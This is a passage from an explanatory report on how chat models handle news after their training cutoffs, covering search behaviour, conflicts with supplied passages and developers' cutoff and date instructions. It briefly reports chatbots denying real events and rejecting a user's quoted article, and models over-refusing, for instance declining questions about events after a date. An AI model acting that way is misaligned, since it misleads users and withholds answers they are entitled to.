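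The decision to search also varies widely between developers' models. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models. GPT-5.3 searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 58%, Grok 4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Developers' instructions account for part of the variation. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3's total. Most of the difference between those two therefore came from the models themselves.

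Web search did not always improve answers. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which a model had chosen to search and compared its answers with search on and off. With search on, the average score for factual accuracy, out of 5, rose from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3 but fell from 3.41 to 3.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Language models scored the answers, and a model with outdated knowledge could mark a correct statement about recent events as false.

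Search can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that had an answer, but worse at declining to answer questions that had none, such as those with a false premise. Models declined more often when the results contained direct evidence against the premise. Such evidence is often missing for an invented event, because people rarely write articles to report that something did not happen. The model may instead find true reports about the people involved and build an answer from those.

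### From the query to the answer

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested what happens after a model decides to search. The reported tests date from August 2026 and used 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a certain company. The models could search up to twice per question. They got every question wrong when they did not search, so the errors divide into two groups:

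| Model | Correct | Wrong without searching | Wrong after searching | Correct with a fixed Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 68% | 13% | 19% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 8% | 21% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 9% | 30% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 6% | 28% | 88% |

For all four models, most errors came after a search. The questions were in the present tense, which probably helped the models recognise that they needed to search. With questions like Earp's, missed searches might account for a larger share of the errors.

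For the last column, Kale had a program run a Google search for every question, rather than leaving the decision to the models. The model summarised the titles and snippets of the top two results, then answered from that summary. Accuracy rose by 19 to 25 percentage points. The comparison favours this method, because Kale designed the questions so that one of the top two results of an ordinary search would contain the answer. Still, it shows that the models could answer most of the questions when they received the right text.

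Two annotators examined 75 wrong answers per model to find out why the searches had failed. For GPT-5 mini and the two Claude models, a poor query was to blame in 39% to 45% of cases, and outdated or inadequate sources in 40% to 48%. In only 11% to 16% had the model found the right information and failed to use it. (The percentages published for GPT-5 add up to 107.)

A query can go wrong because it is much shorter than the user's request. Amani and colleagues also studied about 171,000 conversations donated by users of four chatbots. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all of the queries had fewer than 15. When a chatbot ran several searches for one prompt, the later queries tended to add names, places and exact dates. These details usually narrow the search, but a model that is mistaken about the year could add the wrong one and find only old pages. Other mistaken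 beliefs can affect a query in the same way. If ChatGPT had searched for Machado's Sakharov Prize, the results would have confirmed that she won it and might not have mentioned the Nobel.

The choice of pages also depends on the search tool. ChatGPT's search tool returned an average of 14 pages per query, while DeepSeek's returned 5. Reddit and YouTube were among the most frequent sources for ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's results. Publishers can block chatbots from their sites, but an earlier Tow Center test, CJR's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News*, found that chatbots sometimes answered correctly about publishers that had blocked them and sometimes failed on questions about publishers that allowed access.

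Even when a chatbot's search succeeds and its answer includes links, part of the answer may come from the model's training. Amani and colleagues split answers into claims and compared each one with the pages the chatbot had found. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of those pages. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the link next to them.

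### When a page contradicts the model

When models are given a passage about an event missing from their training data, they usually answer according to the passage, whether or not it is true. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) showed this with 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' cutoffs. Without a passage, the models answered at most 10% correctly. Lai and Huang then had Gemini 3 Flash write two passages for each question, one with the right answer and one with a plausible wrong answer.

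They tried two prompts. The plain one told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and warned that the passage might be incorrect. The checking prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline.

| Model | Right answer from true passage, plain prompt | Wrong answer from false passage, plain prompt | Right answer from true passage, checking prompt | Wrong answer from false passage, checking prompt |
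|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 92% | 78% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 81% | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87% | 94% | 82% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 93% | 63% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 89% | 63% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 72% | 56% | 61% |

These figures show how much a reader can conclude from a model's agreement with a passage. By Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies the odds that the passage is true by

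$$\frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{true passage})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{false passage})}$$

With the plain prompt, this ratio is 0.94 for GPT-5.1 and between 0.89 and 1.07 for all six models. A ratio of 1 means that agreement is no evidence either way. The checking prompt lowered the ratio for every model, to between 0.71 and 0.92. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated fewer false answers, but its true answers fell even more, mostly because it declined to answer. A model with no memory of an event has nothing to check a single passage against, so asking it to check mainly changes how willing it is to answer.

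Knowledge of the event does make some models less likely to repeat the false answer. On events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' cutoffs, GPT-5.1 repeated it 43% of the time and o4-mini 34%. The other three models tested on these events still repeated it about 80% of the time. Real search results would give a model more evidence than Lai and Huang's passages, which had no named source and came one at a time. Several independent outlets reporting the same event are much better evidence than one anonymous paragraph.

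ChatGPT may have rejected Earp's quotation from the *New York Times* partly because it had already committed itself to an answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this effect with 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each paired with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. When the sentence accompanied the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the model had already answered the question in the conversation, the rates fell to 85% and 84%. For DeepSeek V3 the rate fell from 96% to 53%, although about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

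Models were also less likely to abandon well-known facts. After committing to an answer, Claude gave it up on 95% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 72% of those about the most-viewed. Machado's Sakharov Prize was well documented and gave ChatGPT a plausible explanation for the supposed mistake in the *Times*, which may have made the denial harder to correct.

But commitment can explain only part of this, since most models in that experiment still abandoned their position most of the time. A model can also discount results from its own search, as Gemini 3 Pro did when its reasoning treated them as fiction. If commitment does matter, starting a new conversation with the article in the first message should work better than continuing to argue with a model that denies an event.

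### Tests on current news in August 2026

Errors about recent events were still common in the second half of 2026. The four models in Kale's August tests got 29% to 39% of the questions wrong with search available. The questions covered only facts that had changed, so the error rate for news questions in general could be quite different. All four are older than Claude Fable 5, and newer models may do better.

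Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested models on false claims in the news and found that several gave misinformation about wars, quarrels in the royal family and AI-generated images. Some of these errors came after Full Fact had published articles on the claims, so a correct page on the web did not prevent them.

Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported a better result. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

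Both tests used false claims, so a chatbot that denied every surprising story would have scored well. To measure how often chatbots deny real news, researchers would need to ask about many true, surprising events within hours of each one, as WIRED did for Maduro's capture.

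## What developers tell models and users about cutoffs

A developer can tell a model when its training data ends and what today's date is, and can tell users which period the model knows well. Anthropic publishes more of what it tells its models than its main competitors do, but some of its dates conflict.

### Published cutoffs in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a June 2026 cutoff for its four latest models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), so its cutoff was more than four months old at release.

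The overview refers readers to the Transparency Hub for each model's reliable knowledge cutoff and training data cutoff. But the hub's model report, dated 2 October (Anthropic, 2026), gives neither cutoff for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. The newest model with a cutoff listed there is Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026.

OpenAI publishes one exact cutoff date per model, such as 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5. Google gives only a month. In mid-2026 its documentation listed January 2025 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same as for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Someone using either newer model in December 2026 would have a deployment gap of about 22 months. Among developers of downloadable models, Meta gives December 2023 for Llama 3.3 in both its documentation and its chat template. MiniMax puts January 2026 in the template for M3, and Alibaba's prompts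 for recent Qwen models give only the year.

### Anthropic's two dates

Since at least Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic has distinguished between the end of a model's training data and its reliable cutoff, the date when its dependable knowledge ends. A footnote in the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives these dates for Sonnet 3.7 as November 2024 and the end of October 2024. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* had a separate row for each date. The last column below uses the illustrative curve for delayed coverage to estimate how much of the text eventually written about an event at the reliable cutoff already existed when the training data ended.

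| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Months between them | Share of eventual text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | November 2024 | 1 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 | 34% |
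| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 0 | 0% |

The gap between the dates grew to six months and then disappeared, though it would be similar for every model if the reliable cutoff marked a fixed level of coverage. Anthropic may have become better at collecting recent text, or it may have changed how it chooses the reliable cutoff. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* defines that cutoff as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", but it gives no threshold that would show which explanation is right.

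A gap of zero between the reliable cutoff and the end of the training data is hard to reconcile with how little the data covers the last months before it ends. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely answered questions correctly about news from the final month of its reliable period, even though its training data ran for three more months. Users of the newer models should probably be cautious about answers on the last few months before the reliable cutoff.

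### Conflicting dates for Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Willison (2025) noted in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Anthropic's comparison table gave March 2025 as the end of the models' training data, while their system prompt gave the end of January as their reliable cutoff. Both dates can be right. The models' system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, also gives March for the public web data, as did Anthropic's help page that July.

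The conflict came from the Transparency Hub, where Anthropic in July 2025 described the two models' knowledge as "most extensive and reliable" up to March 2025. This applied the definition of the reliable cutoff to the training data date. Readers of the hub would have trusted the models on February and March, although, according to the models' own prompt, they couldn't answer reliably about those months.

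Claude Sonnet 4's last drop in score on the news-based test came in December 2024, which supports the earlier date, although refusals account for much of that drop. Willison suggests a possible reason for giving the model the earlier date, which is to keep it from answering confidently from early reports that later proved incomplete. On the illustrative curve, even for an event on 1 February, only 15% of the eventual text would have been written by the end of March.

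Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a similar problem. In June 2026, its help page gave August 2025 as the end of the model's training data, while its models overview gave August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end of the training data. For Haiku 4.5, the help page gave the end of the training data, so its list mixed the two kinds of date without labelling them.

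An older version of the help page, which Willison (2023) quoted in October 2023, described the uncertainty better. It dated Claude's data to December 2022 but added that Claude "may know some events into early 2023".

### How Claude's instructions changed

Anthropic is the only major AI developer that publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, according to Willison, and its archive goes back to July 2024. By May 2025, the prompt for Claude 4 told the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in January 2025" would when talking to someone from today's date. This wording gives the model its cutoff and the current date, and makes clear that the user has lived through the time between them.

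The prompt also told Claude to neither agree with nor deny claims about events after its cutoff. Elsewhere, it told Claude to check users' messages for false statements and to think carefully before accepting a correction, because users make mistakes too. Those instructions make sense for a claim about 1995, but they could encourage Claude to deny claims about last month, which the cutoff paragraph was meant to prevent.

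By February 2026, the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 went further, according to Anthropic's archive. Anthropic instructed the model to answer questions such as who holds an office with its latest information, warn that this might be outdated, and suggest web search. The model was to mention its cutoff only when relevant. In May, Anthropic shortened the cutoff paragraph for Opus 4.8 from about 250 words to about 140 but kept all its main instructions.

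In the September 2026 prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a rule about individual facts. It tells Claude to say when it can't verify a name, figure or web address it gives, and to say that it doesn't know "rather than guessing" when it has no real basis for one. The rule covers gaps in Claude's knowledge from before the cutoff, which a cutoff date alone doesn't address.

The November 2026 prompts keep the rule against confirming or denying later events. Had ChatGPT followed such a rule, it would not have given its first reply to Earp. But the rule can make a model too neutral. If a user has pasted a credible article about an event and the model still neither confirms nor denies the event, it is withholding a useful judgement.

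### The line about the president

The May 2025 prompt also included a notice about the 2024 US election, with the statement "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States". Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the notice was still in the prompt for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 but was gone from the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April. The prompts themselves confirm this and show that the notice was already missing from the prompt for Sonnet 4.6, which came out 12 days after Opus 4.6.

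Willison explains that without the notice, Opus 4.6 would have denied that Trump was president, because Trump had falsely claimed for years to have won the 2020 election and models had learned to reject that claim. Opus 4.7 no longer needed the notice because its reliable knowledge extended to January 2026.

The dates partly support this explanation:

| Model | Reliable cutoff | Time since the inauguration on 20 January 2025 | Notice in the prompt |
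|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | End of January 2025 | 11 days | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | End of May 2025 | 4 months | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Beginning of August 2025 | 6 months | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | 12 months | No |

Opus 4.6 had months of training text about the new presidency. If it still denied that Trump was president, this was probably because older text outweighed the newer text, as in the example of the former prime minister. But Willison describes no test of Opus 4.6 without the notice, and Anthropic may have kept the notice as a precaution.

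### From offering to search to searching first

The published prompts leave out the instructions for tools such as web search. Leaked copies suggest that these instructions changed more than the paragraph about the cutoff did. In May 2025, Willison counted 6,471 tokens of search instructions. They told Claude to search when a topic was changing quickly or lay beyond its cutoff, and to answer from memory and offer to search in unclear cases.

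*Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an annotated comparison of leaked app prompts, shows the opposite rule in April 2026. A new section tells Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and says that confidence "is not an excuse to skip search". Its examples are officeholders, prices, laws and the newest product in a category. Anthropic has not published this section, so its wording is less certain than that of the published prompts.

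The new rule addresses a real weakness, because a model can be most confident about a fact that was true for years and has just changed. But it might not cover Earp's question, which gave no sign that the award was recent.

### Who receives these instructions

The published instructions apply to Claude's website and mobile apps, but developers using the API have to supply the date. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompts for Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Cowork, a tool for office work, are unpublished.

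OpenAI gives GPT-5 a hidden prompt that includes both the date and the cutoff, even through the API. This helps developers who forget to supply the date, but they cannot remove an outdated cutoff, such as the one users found with GPT-5.4. Anthropic instead gives developers full control, which leaves the model without a date if they do nothing. Google's practice is less clear, because users of AI Studio could only guess whether it was passing the date to Gemini.

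A developer using Claude Fable 5.2 in early December 2026 could write: "Today is 5 December 2026. Your training data ends in June 2026, so important events may have happened that you have no record of." The date can become wrong if the conversation lasts for days. Willison notes that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts new system messages partway through a conversation. An application could use one to correct the date.

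Users of the apps can also switch models during a conversation, so it can include cutoffs stated by different models. For this reason, the November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 includes a warning that earlier messages giving a different cutoff "may still be accurate".

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the cutoff in the prompt | A wrong self-reported cutoff | Uncertainty about which earlier facts the model learned | Someone has to keep the date correct |
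| Stating today's date | A wrong current year, and date calculations | The missing facts | The prompt changes every day |
| Listing key events | Denials of the listed events | Every other event | Upkeep and longer prompts |
| Training a model to expect a deployment gap | Poor handling of recent events, even without a prompt | The missing facts | New training examples, and a risk of too many refusals |
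| Searching by default | Many of the missing facts | Poor queries and unreliable pages | Time and computation |

The cutoff and today's date are much more useful together than separately, because a model can use them to calculate how much history it has missed. For Opus 4.7 on 9 November 2026, that is about nine months.

There is little evidence that stating the cutoff in the prompt helps. OpenAI said that GPT-4o mini made more mistakes about the previous year without a stated cutoff, but it published no figures. A wrong date can also do harm. If the stated cutoff is too early, the model leaves out facts it learned in training, as GPT-5.4 apparently did. If it is too late, the model may deny that an event happened because its training data didn't cover it. Leaving out facts is usually the less serious error, so there is good reason to put the reliable cutoff in the prompt rather than the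 later training data date.

The evidence on telling models today's date is better but mixed. In the Stanford experiments, some models always answered with the year stated in their prompt, others usually didn't, and Gemini 3 sometimes treated a correct date as part of a fictional scenario.

A date adds only a few tokens to a prompt, but its position affects the cost of processing the prompt. Caching saves developers money by reusing the computation for a prompt up to the first change, so when the date changes, everything after it must be recomputed. Claude 4's prompt gave the date near the beginning, while Fable 5.1's gives it a few lines from the end, which Willison points out makes sense for caching.

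Lists of events are precise but don't scale. The Opus 5 prompt has a notice of about 140 words on the suspension of Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that it explicitly tells the model not to deny that the suspension happened. Willison (2026) describes its purpose as preventing incorrect answers. One notice of that length for every week of an 11-month gap would take

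$$48 \times 140 = 6{,}720 \text{ words}$$

and Machado's prize might still not make the list.

Someone also has to keep each notice up to date for each model. The suspension came after Opus 4.7's cutoff too, but the November 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) omits it, even though Anthropic had updated that prompt to list its newest models. In November, the Opus 5 prompt still described a system for redirecting some requests as "very recent", although the system dated from the summer. Models also tend to bring up whatever is in their prompts, as Willison observes, so Anthropic told Claude in the election notice not to mention the election unless it was relevant.

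Training is the only remedy in the table that works when a prompt contains nothing about dates, which is often the case with API calls and downloaded models. Google DeepMind's experiment with example answers suggests that such training can work. A developer could write examples in which the assistant has no record of an event, considers the time since its training, and treats the event as possible. The developer would also need examples with invented events, or the model could learn to accept every event a user mentions. A model that learns to decline every question about events after a certain date, as GPT-4o may have done, can't use whatever it knows about the later period.

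Customers cannot easily tell whether a developer has done this training well. The Transparency Hub summarises five kinds of honesty test for Claude Sonnet 5.5, including one for made-up facts and one for honesty under pressure, but none measures whether the model denies real events from after its cutoff.

Searching by default does the most for users because it can supply the missing facts, but it is also the most expensive remedy. At Fable 5.2's price of 8 dollars per million input tokens, instructions as long as those from May 2025 would cost, before any saving from caching,

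$$\frac{6{,}471 \times 8}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.05 \text{ dollars per request}$$

or about 52 dollars for every thousand requests. The pages that each search returns add to that, and the user has to wait.

A rule to always search would also not have prevented most of the errors in Kale's tests, because the models made them after searching. Better queries and better pages would have helped those models more than a stricter rule about when to search.
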